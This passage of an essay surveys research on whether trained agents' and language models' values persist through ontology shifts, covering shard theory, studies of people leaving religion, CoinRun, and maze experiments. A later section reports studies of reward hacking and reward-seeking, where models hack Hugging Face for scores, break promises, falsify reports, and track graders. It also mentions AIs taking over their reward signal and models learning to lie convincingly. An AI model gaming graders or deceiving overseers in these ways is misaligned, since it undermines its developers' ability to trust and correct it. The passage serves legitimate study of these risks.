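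Another reply in the same discussion treats self-reflection as a context like any other. If rewards can make a shard active near diamonds, they can also make it active while an AI thinks about its own values. Trainers could prompt an AI to reflect, then reward it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. Some of this would happen anyway, because the AI would reflect a little during ordinary training. It isn't known how far rewards for finding diamonds in mazes would make the diamond-shard active in reflection.

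The proposal has a timing problem. In Turner's plan, the diamond-shard forms before the AI understands its training, so the AI can't pretend to like diamonds. An AI that can reflect is much more likely to understand what its trainers want to hear, and rewarding it for a conclusion may teach it to state the conclusion without being influenced by it. One participant, who wanted to train a million AIs in slightly different ways and compare their values, conceded that the AIs that seemed better might only be better liars. The trainers would also have to anticipate the conflicts that matter, and some of those may involve concepts the AI doesn't have yet.

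### Values that can follow new ways of thinking

A value that survives one round of reflection can still be lost as the agent learns more. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the theory of minds and AI alignment, argues that a value will not be carried over if it can't be adapted to new ways of thinking.

Benson-Tilsen gives the example of wanting a parliamentary government. Someone who wants this wants people to discuss whatever comes up, hear different perspectives and negotiate a plan under agreed rules, rather than to pass particular laws or budgets. Nobody could list in advance all the outcomes this favours without more or less simulating the debates. Because the value is about how people decide, it can also apply to issues that involve concepts nobody has thought of. Benson-Tilsen calls it a process value, and thinks such values can carry what people care about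 from one set of concepts to another.

But a parliament has to understand new developments to stay in power. Benson-Tilsen imagines one that can deal with any matter people bring before it, but doesn't understand a new technology that is powerful enough to shift power elsewhere. To its members, its procedures still seem to cover everything. Meanwhile, those who understand the technology have no reason to let the parliament control it, and eventually they replace the parliament. In a mind, the new technology might be a new way of thinking. The parliament could try to suppress this, but its police would have to understand it well enough to recognise it.

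For shards, this means a value can lose influence even if nothing opposes it. The doctor who moved to public health wanted her patients to recover, but her new model contained only rates of disease. If her ambition applies easily to rates, it will guide more and more of her decisions. Her concern for patients may be as strong as ever, but it will influence fewer decisions.

This is more serious if the new way of thinking takes over the decisions that the old value used to guide. Physics students learn a powerful new way of thinking from quantum mechanics, but they rarely use it to choose their friends. By contrast, an AI that redesigned its whole method of planning would use the new method for every decision.

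A value that can adapt to new ideas may also change in other respects. A parliament that adapts to everything, for example, may keep its procedures but pass laws its founders would have hated, because those laws depend on the people and ideas that enter it.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that human values are spread throughout the mind. A friendship partly consists of noticing the friend in a crowd more readily than one would notice an acquaintance, and of having skills that work best when the friend is there. These habits and skills can help restore one another. If two friends drift apart, one may still notice the other across the street, and the friendship can start again. If someone lost every memory and habit that involved the friend, any warmth they still felt on seeing the friend would probably fade.

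He makes a similar point about reaching for blueberries, where it is hard to say whether the value is in the circuits that control the hand, the ones that recognise the fruit, or deeper ones that coordinate both. The hand and recognition circuits count as part of the value too, because a person has to know what blueberries are to value them, and learns this partly by handling them. Someone with very different hands would learn it differently, but would still need something to do the job that hands do.

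If this is right, an ontology shift is less likely to destroy a value all at once, because many concepts and habits support the value and the shift may change only a few of them. The value would also be harder to compile. A note that reads "she is a good friend" gives a planner something definite to use, and Benson-Tilsen grants that a trusted message of this kind could be enough to state the value, but it would leave out most of what made up the friendship.

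He also describes compiling as reading one's own mind as if someone had written it, which people sometimes do. A man who decides God gave him a voice so he could sing has found a new value in something he already had. What he finds depends on who he thinks the author was. If he thought evolution had produced the voice, he might decide it was for warning his relatives about predators. An AI could read itself as a flawed attempt by people to build a helper, and would then treat its goals as provisional, including the ones it had just compiled. That would make it easier to correct, but only if it kept this reading of itself while other things changed.

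### A strong urge and a weak interest

These accounts make different predictions about an AI with a strong reluctance to deceive people, which is active in conversation but not during reflection, and a weak interest in mathematics, which is active whenever it reflects.

| Account | Strong reluctance to deceive | Weak interest in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | Counts for a lot once the planner notices it, unless the planner reads it as a mere reflex | Counts for little, unless the planner reorganises other goals around it |
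| Soares | Could spread to every situation or disappear | Could take over or disappear |
| Turner | At risk, especially if the shards active during reflection oppose it | Gets a modest share in the handshake |
| The commenter on ice cream | Becomes an urge to plan around | Gets extended, and may dominate |
| Reflection as a trainable context | Survives if rewards have also made it active during reflection | Fades if rewards during reflection favour something else |
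| Benson-Tilsen | Loses influence if it can't follow new ways of thinking | Gains influence if it can |

Developers might be able to test some of these predictions by showing the AI a record of its own behaviour so that it learns about its reluctance. If Ruthenis is right and the AI interprets the reluctance as a value, it should begin to avoid deception in situations that never used to trigger the reluctance, such as writing a report that nobody has asked about. If the commenter is right, it should look for ways to deceive people without triggering the reluctance, such as having another program send the misleading message. The AI would be equally honest in ordinary conversation in both cases, so the developers would have to examine its plans.

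## What people's changes of world view show

Turner treats people as evidence that values can survive an ontology shift. He thinks people handle such shifts well and that something about how they learn must explain this. He thinks researchers could identify it by studying how values form during a person's life. He wants to understand the underlying principles and doesn't propose copying the human procedure into an AI.

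In a discussion with Turner, Armstrong doubted that people do so well. Before contraception, people had a bundle of values that included enjoying sex and having children. Contraception let them have one without the other, and many now pursue the enjoyment alone. Most people today would say that nothing essential was lost, but Armstrong thinks people surveyed beforehand would have given very mixed answers. On his account, the value split, people decided afterwards which part had been their "true" value, and they now remember that choice as an extension of the old value. Turner replied that the two desires probably came from different kinds of reinforcement. If so, they may have been separate values all along.

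Armstrong also suggested that the procedure people use might matter more than whatever produced it. People may have an instinctive grasp of numbers below five, but the procedure for addition works on numbers of any size. A procedure for extending values might also work beyond the conditions in which evolution and experience produced it, though he doubted that the purely human version would work all the way up to superintelligence. Turner doubted that the number sense is innate. He added that by "mechanism" he meant the principles by which the procedure operates. Armstrong wasn't sure that they disagreed much.

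### Keeping the everyday picture

People may cope well with new physics because they hardly use it. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house until a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics. The robot's utility function takes coins and furniture as input, so it crashes when it receives particles. A person who learns the same physics still divides the world into self, other people and "dumb matter". Wei Dai thinks people keep this everyday picture and their values, and add a few rules for when to consult the physics, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain.

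If this is right, the physics student's values carry over because they never needed to be translated into the new ontology. The student's case is then good evidence that an agent can learn a new ontology without translating its values into it, but poor evidence about what happens when an agent does translate them.

Wei Dai expects the human method to fail once the everyday picture no longer fits, for example if people can copy themselves or merge into group minds. One reader noted that uploading minds to computers would cause difficulty for anyone who wants everyone's views to count equally. If a voter makes a thousand copies of himself, the old value doesn't determine whether the copies get one vote or a thousand.

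Another reader saw no crisis, since learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. A third asked for a concrete case where applying morality had become a serious problem, and someone offered the question of when a fetus begins to feel pain. People ordinarily think of pain as something a person either has or doesn't have, which helps little with a being that is gradually becoming a person.

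Wei Dai didn't regard losing faith in God as a severe crisis, because the new world is the believer's world without God, and it still contains selves, other people and matter. But a small change in ontology can still have a large effect on behaviour. One reader imagined someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else, so that other concerns only break ties. Exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. If one plan is even a millionth less likely to displease God, this person chooses it however much suffering it causes. If this person stops believing in God, all plans tie on that criterion, and the other concerns decide everything.

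### Needs beneath the goals

People may also recover from such changes because their deepest values don't depend on the concepts that change. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* treats human values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. In a later discussion, he suggested that the core values underneath are feelings, such as feeling loved, safe or competent, and that most ontological crises don't change these values. An athlete who sees sport as a fundamental part of who he is may, after becoming disabled, eventually build a new identity that meets the same needs.

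Sotala also gives the example of American law, which used to give landowners everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". The invention of the aeroplane raised the question of whether owners could forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The old concept of ownership had not specified a height because nothing had depended on it, so versions with and without a right to forbid flights both fitted every earlier dispute. Sotala guesses that people chose between them by consulting their other values and interests: a high-flying plane does the owner no harm, and nobody could run an airline if every landowner had to give permission.

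One reader asked how someone in a crisis could judge which new world view would best fulfil their values if the crisis had left those values undefined. Sotala answered that feelings such as being loved depend on patterns close to the senses. An infant wants to make its caregivers smile, and its idea of being loved develops from there, so a change of world view rarely affects the part of the mind that computes the feeling. This gives people some of the protection that a goal defined over sensor readings gives an AI. It presumably has the same weakness, since a convincing pretence of love could satisfy the need for love.

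Sotala himself pointed out a complication in this account. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want to share for its own sake. If that desire no longer depends on praise, it won't automatically be rebuilt from her basic needs when her concepts change. However, Sotala later suspected that such desires never become fully independent.

### People who leave a religion

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2020) examined what remains when people stop being religious by comparing people who were currently, formerly and never religious. Its first study surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom had left a religion. In all three places, currently religious people scored highest on measures such as how helpful they considered themselves, never religious people scored lowest, and formerly religious people scored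 in between.

Because self-descriptions can mislead, the second study, of 1,626 people, measured behaviour. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer up to 15 minutes for another survey. *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020) reports that former believers donated less than believers but more than the never religious. The volunteering results gave less support to the idea of a residue, because among those who agreed to help, believers gave more time than former believers or the never religious.

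Young also suspected that asking about religion first had reminded current and former believers of religious ideals and inflated their scores. Van Tongeren thought this unlikely because the participants had answered so many different questions. Other evidence suggests that asking about religion first could even have lowered their scores. Galen, Fles and Dunlap (2023), in *Binding Moral Foundations and Moral Self-Image Ratings Are Attenuated*, found that people rated their own moral identity lower after answering questions about religion than before.

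*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) found the same ordering of the three groups in people's support for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in two studies, of 312 and 957 people. A third study surveyed 2,071 adolescents and young adults four times and suggested that the residue may fade. *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation by researchers from this project, reports that young people who had left a religion still valued security, conformity and tradition more than those who had never had one, but the difference for benevolence was not statistically significant. The residue was strongest among former evangelical Protestants.

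These results seem to favour extension, because people kept much of what they valued after losing the beliefs that had supported it. If a value extends and then slowly fades, this may be because people no longer have the prayers, services and company that used to reinforce it, as shard theory would predict.

*Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026) surveyed 1,304 American adults and didn't find the residue. Believers, former believers and people who were never religious didn't differ significantly in values concerning cooperation, such as family and deference. This is weaker evidence against the residue than it seems, because if believers and the never religious have the same values, former believers have nothing distinctive to retain. The result for spiritual well-being is stronger evidence, because believers reported a smaller gap between their ideals and their lives, and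 former believers resembled the never religious. However, only 20% of former believers said that they had once been deeply committed, so many may not have had much faith before they left.

### Values that changed before the beliefs

A comparison between groups can't show whether religion shaped people's values or people with certain values were more likely to stay religious. Suppose lifelong believers score 60 for how much they value tradition, people who have never been religious score 40, and believers who will later leave already score 50. Even if nobody's score ever changes, a survey will find former believers in the middle, although religion had no effect on their values.

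Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, avoided part of this problem by following the same 632 Chinese Protestants over time. Within three years, 188 of them left their faith. With a few exceptions, the values and beliefs of those who left changed no differently from those of the people who stayed. But the leavers had been more like nonbelievers from the start. Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, explains that they already cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more about pleasure, power and making their own choices.

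Hui and colleagues concluded that changes in values and beliefs may begin long before someone leaves. Redefinition therefore seems less likely to describe the departure itself, since a new world view that redefined people's values should have changed them afterwards. The finding doesn't show that values are independent of world views, because the participants may have begun to doubt years earlier, or their values may have made the old beliefs harder to accept.

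The timing is hard to determine because beliefs about God usually change gradually. British data in *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* show many more moves between "yes" and "not sure", or between "not sure" and "no", than between "yes" and "no". *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2023) tracked 450 people who left a religion and found that their religious beliefs and practices declined before, during and after they left. Changes in personality were generally small.

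Joining a religion may affect values more than leaving one. PsyPost (2018) described another three-year study, in which 46 of 455 non-Christians became Christians, and Hui reported important changes in their values as they converted. Converts may gain a community and teachings that promote certain values, whereas people who leave often have no new creed to learn. Yet Bleidorn and colleagues found that their 181 converts attended more services and prayed more as conversion approached, but did not believe in God any more strongly. At least in that group, joining a religion involved something other than a change in the world model.

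### Belief, company and habit

Most of this research sorts people by whether they call themselves religious, which is a poor guide to what they believe exists. According to Pew Research Center (2024), most Americans without a religious affiliation still believe in God or another higher power. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, Van Tongeren mentions people who left evangelical churches after the 2016 election but did not necessarily stop believing. These people may have kept their values because their picture of the world hardly changed.

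Gayman (2026), in *New research shows God-believing 'nones' align closely with religious Americans*, reports that unaffiliated people who believe in God are much more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of the religious. The groups also differ in upbringing, company and how they spend their time, so these differences could explain the result instead of belief. A better test would compare people who lost their belief but still attend services with people who still believe but stopped going. If only the first group's values faded, belief was probably sustaining them, whereas the opposite result would suggest that the community was.

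A behaviour can also persist after the value behind it has gone. In the third study by Van Tongeren and colleagues, which used data on 31,604 people in New Zealand, those who left a religion were still relatively likely to volunteer. But someone who has helped at the same food bank every Saturday for ten years may continue out of habit, or because her friends are there. If the food bank closed and she looked for another way to feed people, that would be better evidence of a value. Young makes the related point that being a volunteer can be an important identity, whether or not a person is religious.

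By this standard, the donations to Save the Children are better evidence than the volunteering in New Zealand, because the experiment presented people with a new choice. Spending is more ambiguous evidence. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren report three studies with 2,214 participants in which former believers retained some preference for religious products. A former believer might buy a religious candle because she still values what it stands for, or only because her family always had one.

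Fear is a clearer case of something that can persist without being a value. In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, young people described intense fear of divine punishment as they began to leave the church. One was terrified by the thought that leaving meant going to hell. Perhaps these adolescents still half believed in hell. If the fear lasted after the belief was completely gone, it would be like flinching at a spider, a reaction a person may want to get rid of.

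None of this tests Ruthenis's prediction that what people seek after losing their faith depends on what they got out of it. That would require asking believers what they get out of their faith before they lose it. The 2026 survey asked former believers whether their religion had mattered to them in itself or for other reasons, but they may describe their old faith in terms of what they want now.

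### When clear examples become rare

A concept can also shift when a person's theory of the world stays the same. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018, people judged a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. It happened even when the experimenters warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

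People might do this if they judged each dot partly against the others they had seen. Suppose shades run evenly from 0 for purple to 100 for blue, and someone calls the bluest half of the dots "blue", so her boundary is 50. If nine out of ten dots now come from the purple half of the range, the middle dot has a shade of about 28, and she would now call a dot with a shade of 30 blue. These numbers are invented, and a real person's boundary needn't move this far.

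This counts as redefinition in the sense used here, because the new verdicts contradict the old ones. It isn't an ontology shift, since nobody learned a new way to divide up colours or research proposals. But it does show that the content of a value can change without reflection. A reviewer who wants to block unethical research may start rejecting proposals she would once have approved, while feeling that her standards haven't changed.

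The result also complicates Turner's hope that an agent can rely on clear examples instead of definitions. An agent that values diamonds creates more clear examples by making diamonds, but one that wants to remove threats makes clear examples rarer by removing them. If it judges as these people did, it will then start to treat milder things as threats. But a relative standard isn't always a mistake. A nurse on a quiet night can reasonably see patients who would have had to wait on a busy one.

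### How far the human case extends

Critics of Turner's approach have argued that the mechanisms behind human kindness may not work in a very powerful AI. One suggested that people treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power, so anyone might one day need the protection of a rule that everybody counts. Someone who could always destroy any opposition might never learn to care about others. Another critic added that AIs won't face the evolutionary pressures that gave people empathy.

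Defenders of the approach replied that many parents love children who have almost no power over them, and that some people care deeply about animals. Evolution may explain why people have a learning process that produces empathy, but researchers can study that process without repeating evolution. Similarly, the principles of bird flight turned out to work for machines that can lift a ton, which no bird can do. One defender also found the variation between people encouraging, because picking the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no choices. If people differ noticeably in kindness, more selection may produce much greater kindness.

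These replies are a reason to look for the mechanism, but they are mostly about how people come to care about others and provide little evidence on whether that care would survive a new ontology. The studies of religion are more relevant to that question, but the people in them kept their everyday concepts of friends, strangers and pain.

Armstrong thinks human values look stable because humans are limited, and people call whatever parts of themselves stay the same "values". He expects different parts would be stable if people could greatly increase their intelligence and modify themselves at will. Turner asked whether Armstrong really thought that someone who was offered a range of value-changing pills, and could foresee their effects, would choose one that replaced almost all his values. Armstrong answered that this was the wrong way to look at it, and described an AI that runs a company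 and gets its reward from the stock price on a ticker. Like Holtman's paperclip agent, it could take over its reward signal once it was powerful enough, without any change to its reward function.

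## What experiments on trained networks show

Researchers can choose what a neural network learns and in what order, which they can't do with a person. They can also copy a network, teach each copy something different and compare the results. Most of the experiments below change a network's surroundings, beliefs or training rather than its concepts, so they provide only indirect evidence about ontology shifts.

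### Changing the environment

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation because the agent remains competent but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

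An agent that just runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would collect an invisible coin. The real agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that ignored it. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

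In Armstrong's terms, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both natural refactorings of the training reward. The 2023 experiment also tested his idea of concept extrapolation. A second agent kept learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere, but received no reward information there. *CoinRun* reports that this agent generalised correctly. The result supports Armstrong's view that unlabelled experience can help an agent with a splintered goal. However, the agent had already seen levels where the coin wasn't at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could prepare for a split it has never encountered. Levels without reward information, like Armstrong's unlabelled pictures, also can't show which goal is right.

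A network can also keep both goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) studied a network that had learned to reach cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others. Predictions based on three features of the maze were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the features eliminated more than a third of the errors.

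One of these features was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps needed to get there. An agent that weighed the effort of fetching the cheese would go by the number of steps. This network was apparently more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even if a wall made the route long. That is good evidence of an activation context in shard theory's sense. But the network had already finished learning, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to either goal if the network's concepts changed.

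In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained copies of those agents to find a second object. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that the agents had never seen.

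Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two such objects, so its choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the agent would choose A over B with probability

σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For example, if A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time. Brown and Young left some pairs out when they calculated the scores, and for 89.73% of those pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, including in situations their training hadn't covered.

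Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. This is a known tendency of convolutional networks, the kind of image-processing network Brown and Young used. If the robot from the rube factory had a similar network, it would probably prefer blue cubes to red spheres, even though its training gave it no reason to.

Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the two goals shared no features. When the goals did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new one much less, than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that has already learned to find red crosses should learn to value diamonds less if its next goal is a red diamond than if it is a black diamond. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's final values. These results resemble what Turner called "job security", where an established concept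 receives credit that might otherwise have gone to a newer one.

Brown and Young also predicted an agent's preferences quite accurately from its training history, using a model with only a few variables. This is encouraging for anyone who shares Soares's fear that small differences in history will have unpredictable effects. But Soares was mainly worried about agents that reflect, unlike the agents in these experiments.

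The second stage also gave the agents little reason to abandon their first goal, because it was usually missing from the maze. The first value's survival shows that the agents didn't forget it, but not that it could withstand rewards that favoured a rival. The tests measured the agents' choices, not whether their concepts had changed between stages. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to following a value through later learning, but none of them tracks a single value while the concepts it depends on change.

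### Changing the concept behind a behaviour

Language models can do the same thing for different reasons, and the reason may determine what they do elsewhere. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward when it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A game-playing agent that spins its boat in circles to score points is hacking its reward, but it isn't seeking reward because it has no concept of it. A coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

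During training, a coding model that seeks reward may behave exactly like one that wants to do the task. Meinke expects the two to behave differently when the reward-seeker predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. He mentions an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high score, although training had surely never rewarded that action.

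Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, attached different concepts to similar behaviour. They gave an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, tasks with documents describing the conflicting wishes of users, an automated grader and OpenAI's leadership. To make a grader-pleasing version, they told the model to act for the grader and kept only the runs where it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing the grader appeared to be the model's own goal, and trained the model on the edited runs. They made user-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions in the same way.

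The researchers then taught each version new facts about these parties' trivial preferences in coding style. One test used the choice between building a Python list with a loop and building it with a one-line expression called a comprehension. Copies of the grader-pleasing version learned either that the grader liked comprehensions and users liked loops, or the reverse. On short Python tasks, the two groups differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions. The other versions also followed the preferences of the party they had learned to please, so each version had a goal it could pursue using new information.

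The user-pleasing version was less reliable. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over users on average. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already favoured the grader and that the extra training moved it towards users. Like the maze agents, the retrained model seems to have kept some of its earlier preferences when it acquired a new one.

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on open reward hacking had this effect. In their interpretation, this happened because the models had begun to treat the grader's approval and doing the task properly as separate concepts.

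Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by requesting or permitting the hack in the training prompt, so that the model can learn the same action as following instructions instead of cheating. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly reduces the wider misbehaviour but can still generalise in undesirable ways. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that it may help an AI keep good motivations, because a model motivated to follow instructions can then earn almost as much reward as one motivated only by reward.

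This suggests that the concept attached to an action affects how the action generalises. Alternatively, the prompt might simply become part of the activation context, so that the model learns to cheat only when it sees that sentence. Researchers could test this by replacing the permission with an equally unusual but irrelevant sentence. If the model then misbehaved just as little when the irrelevant sentence was absent, the benefit would come from a distinctive cue and not from the idea of permission.

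### Changing beliefs

The facts about coding style came from synthetic documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. Højmark and colleagues trained each model on about 20 million tokens of this text, roughly half for each of two parties. The documents described the parties' preferences but not how AI models behaved, since a model might otherwise just imitate the models in the documents. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or guess that it was being tested.

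In early trials, they taught the model about only one party at a time, and the results were misleading. One version that wanted to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law preferred comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and started using comprehensions. The final method avoids this by always giving two parties opposite preferences. If G is the grader, D is the other party and f is a style, the researchers compare two copies of the model:

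R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here R is how often the copy uses style f. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

They then applied this method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points during its reinforcement learning. None had received safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding styles and two directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, while choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some longer ones.

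In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then decide whether to break the promise to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the opposite. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
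|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed its behaviour, whereas learning that the grader wanted honesty changed it a great deal. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave similar results.

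Much of the late version's honesty was probably a means to the grader's approval, although someone who saw only the copies that believed the grader rewarded honesty might think that the late version valued honesty more than the early one did. The documents changed its beliefs about how to get that approval but not its underlying aim, just as learning about stretching changes what the runner does but not her wish to avoid injury. An agent's behaviour can therefore reverse without either a new value or an ontology shift.

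Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker's aim of winning a grader's approval is undefined when there is no grader. Ngo raised the same problem for an AI that still values reward after its training ends. Such an AI might try to please an imagined grader, look for a real one, or act on its other values instead. The experiments didn't test which it would do.

It is also unclear how common this kind of reward-seeking is. Højmark and colleagues found that models others had trained to hack their rewards were more sensitive to the grader than the original models were. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before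 and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Meinke's statement that models now fairly consistently seek reward therefore doesn't seem to hold for every model that has had this kind of training.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, because a model might think about graders while coding and about users' satisfaction in ordinary conversation. On some tasks, the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small effect there could mean either that the model didn't care about the grader or that it never thought of the relevant fact.

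### Whether networks learn the same concepts

This method requires the model's concept of a grader to match the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues expect it to, because every capable model has strong reasons to distinguish the users it talks to, the grader that scores it and the developer that trains it. They call these concepts natural abstractions, as Wentworth might. The results with gpt-oss-120b partly support this expectation, since documents about a party usually had the predicted effect on the version whose goal was to please that party.

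They also cite evidence from inside Anthropic's models. A monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to hack from harder ones. When researchers adjusted its internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

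Models from two companies therefore seem to have something like a concept of a grader. This is only modest evidence for convergence, because the models may have picked up the concept from the large amount of human writing about grading they learned from. Training also makes this concept unusually useful to them, which isn't true of kindness. Yudkowsky expected values like kindness to depend much more on how the thinker works.

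Two networks could also classify ordinary graders the same way but differ on less typical ones. One might classify a monitor that watches a finished model but can't affect its training as a grader, and the other might not. To show that the concepts were translatable in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, researchers would have to find that one network's representation determined the other's, at least approximately. Comparing the networks on unusual cases would be a good start, since different versions of a concept are most likely to differ there.

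### Varying the training

In CoinRun, the more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents later ignored it, the intended goal. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins scattered across only the rightmost 20% of each level could learn to collect coins anywhere. The coin's position had to vary enough during training to separate the coin from the end of the level, but the agent didn't need to experience every position.

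Varied training tasks help less when the rival goal earns a high reward on all of them. A model that works out what the grader wants can score well on any task, so adding more tasks won't necessarily penalise it. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if reasoning about reward is very unlikely at first, enough diversity can make it dominant by the end of training.

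An example with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose each kind of task has its own useful habit, and one general strategy, working out what the grader wants, is useful for all of them. The general strategy starts with a millionth of each habit's strength. There are 40 rewards, divided equally among the kinds of task, and each reward doubles the strength of everything that helped earn it.

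| Kinds of task | Times each habit doubles | Times the general strategy doubles | Final strength of the general strategy relative to a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | About 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | About 1,070 |

The amount of training is the same in each row. The general strategy benefits because it contributes to every reward, while each habit contributes to only some of them.

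Motives other than reward-seeking can be just as general. A sincere wish to do what users want would also help with most tasks, and would earn less reward mainly where graders rewarded something else. Redwood Research argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that could earn the maximum reward. In Turner's story, every task ends near a diamond, so the AI's interest in diamonds is useful across tasks too. Varied training may therefore favour broad values whether or not they are the right ones.

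Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, is a recent attempt to measure these effects. It introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they would otherwise argue about informally. The paper reports tests of the framework on several models and training set-ups.

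A trait can even spread without earning any reward itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the amount of the trait in a response, w is how much training multiplies that response's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to get a bigger boost.

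For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it flatters the user in 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 50% overall. If training doubles the weight of correct answers, the covariance between weight and flattery is 0.05. Dividing this by the average weight of 1.5 gives a rise in flattery of about 3 percentage points, although nobody rewarded flattery. Soubki and colleagues found that such estimates closely matched the changes they observed in language models.

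This helps explain Soares's worry that rewards for solving hard problems would strengthen goals besides diamonds. Reward can strengthen any disposition that accompanies success. If the two occur together only by chance, though, training on more varied tasks might break the connection.

How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tries to predict what reinforcement learning will do to a model that has so far learned only from examples. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts and earns an average advantage Ā over the alternatives, each batch of training changes its log-weight by

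Δθ = κη · π · Ā

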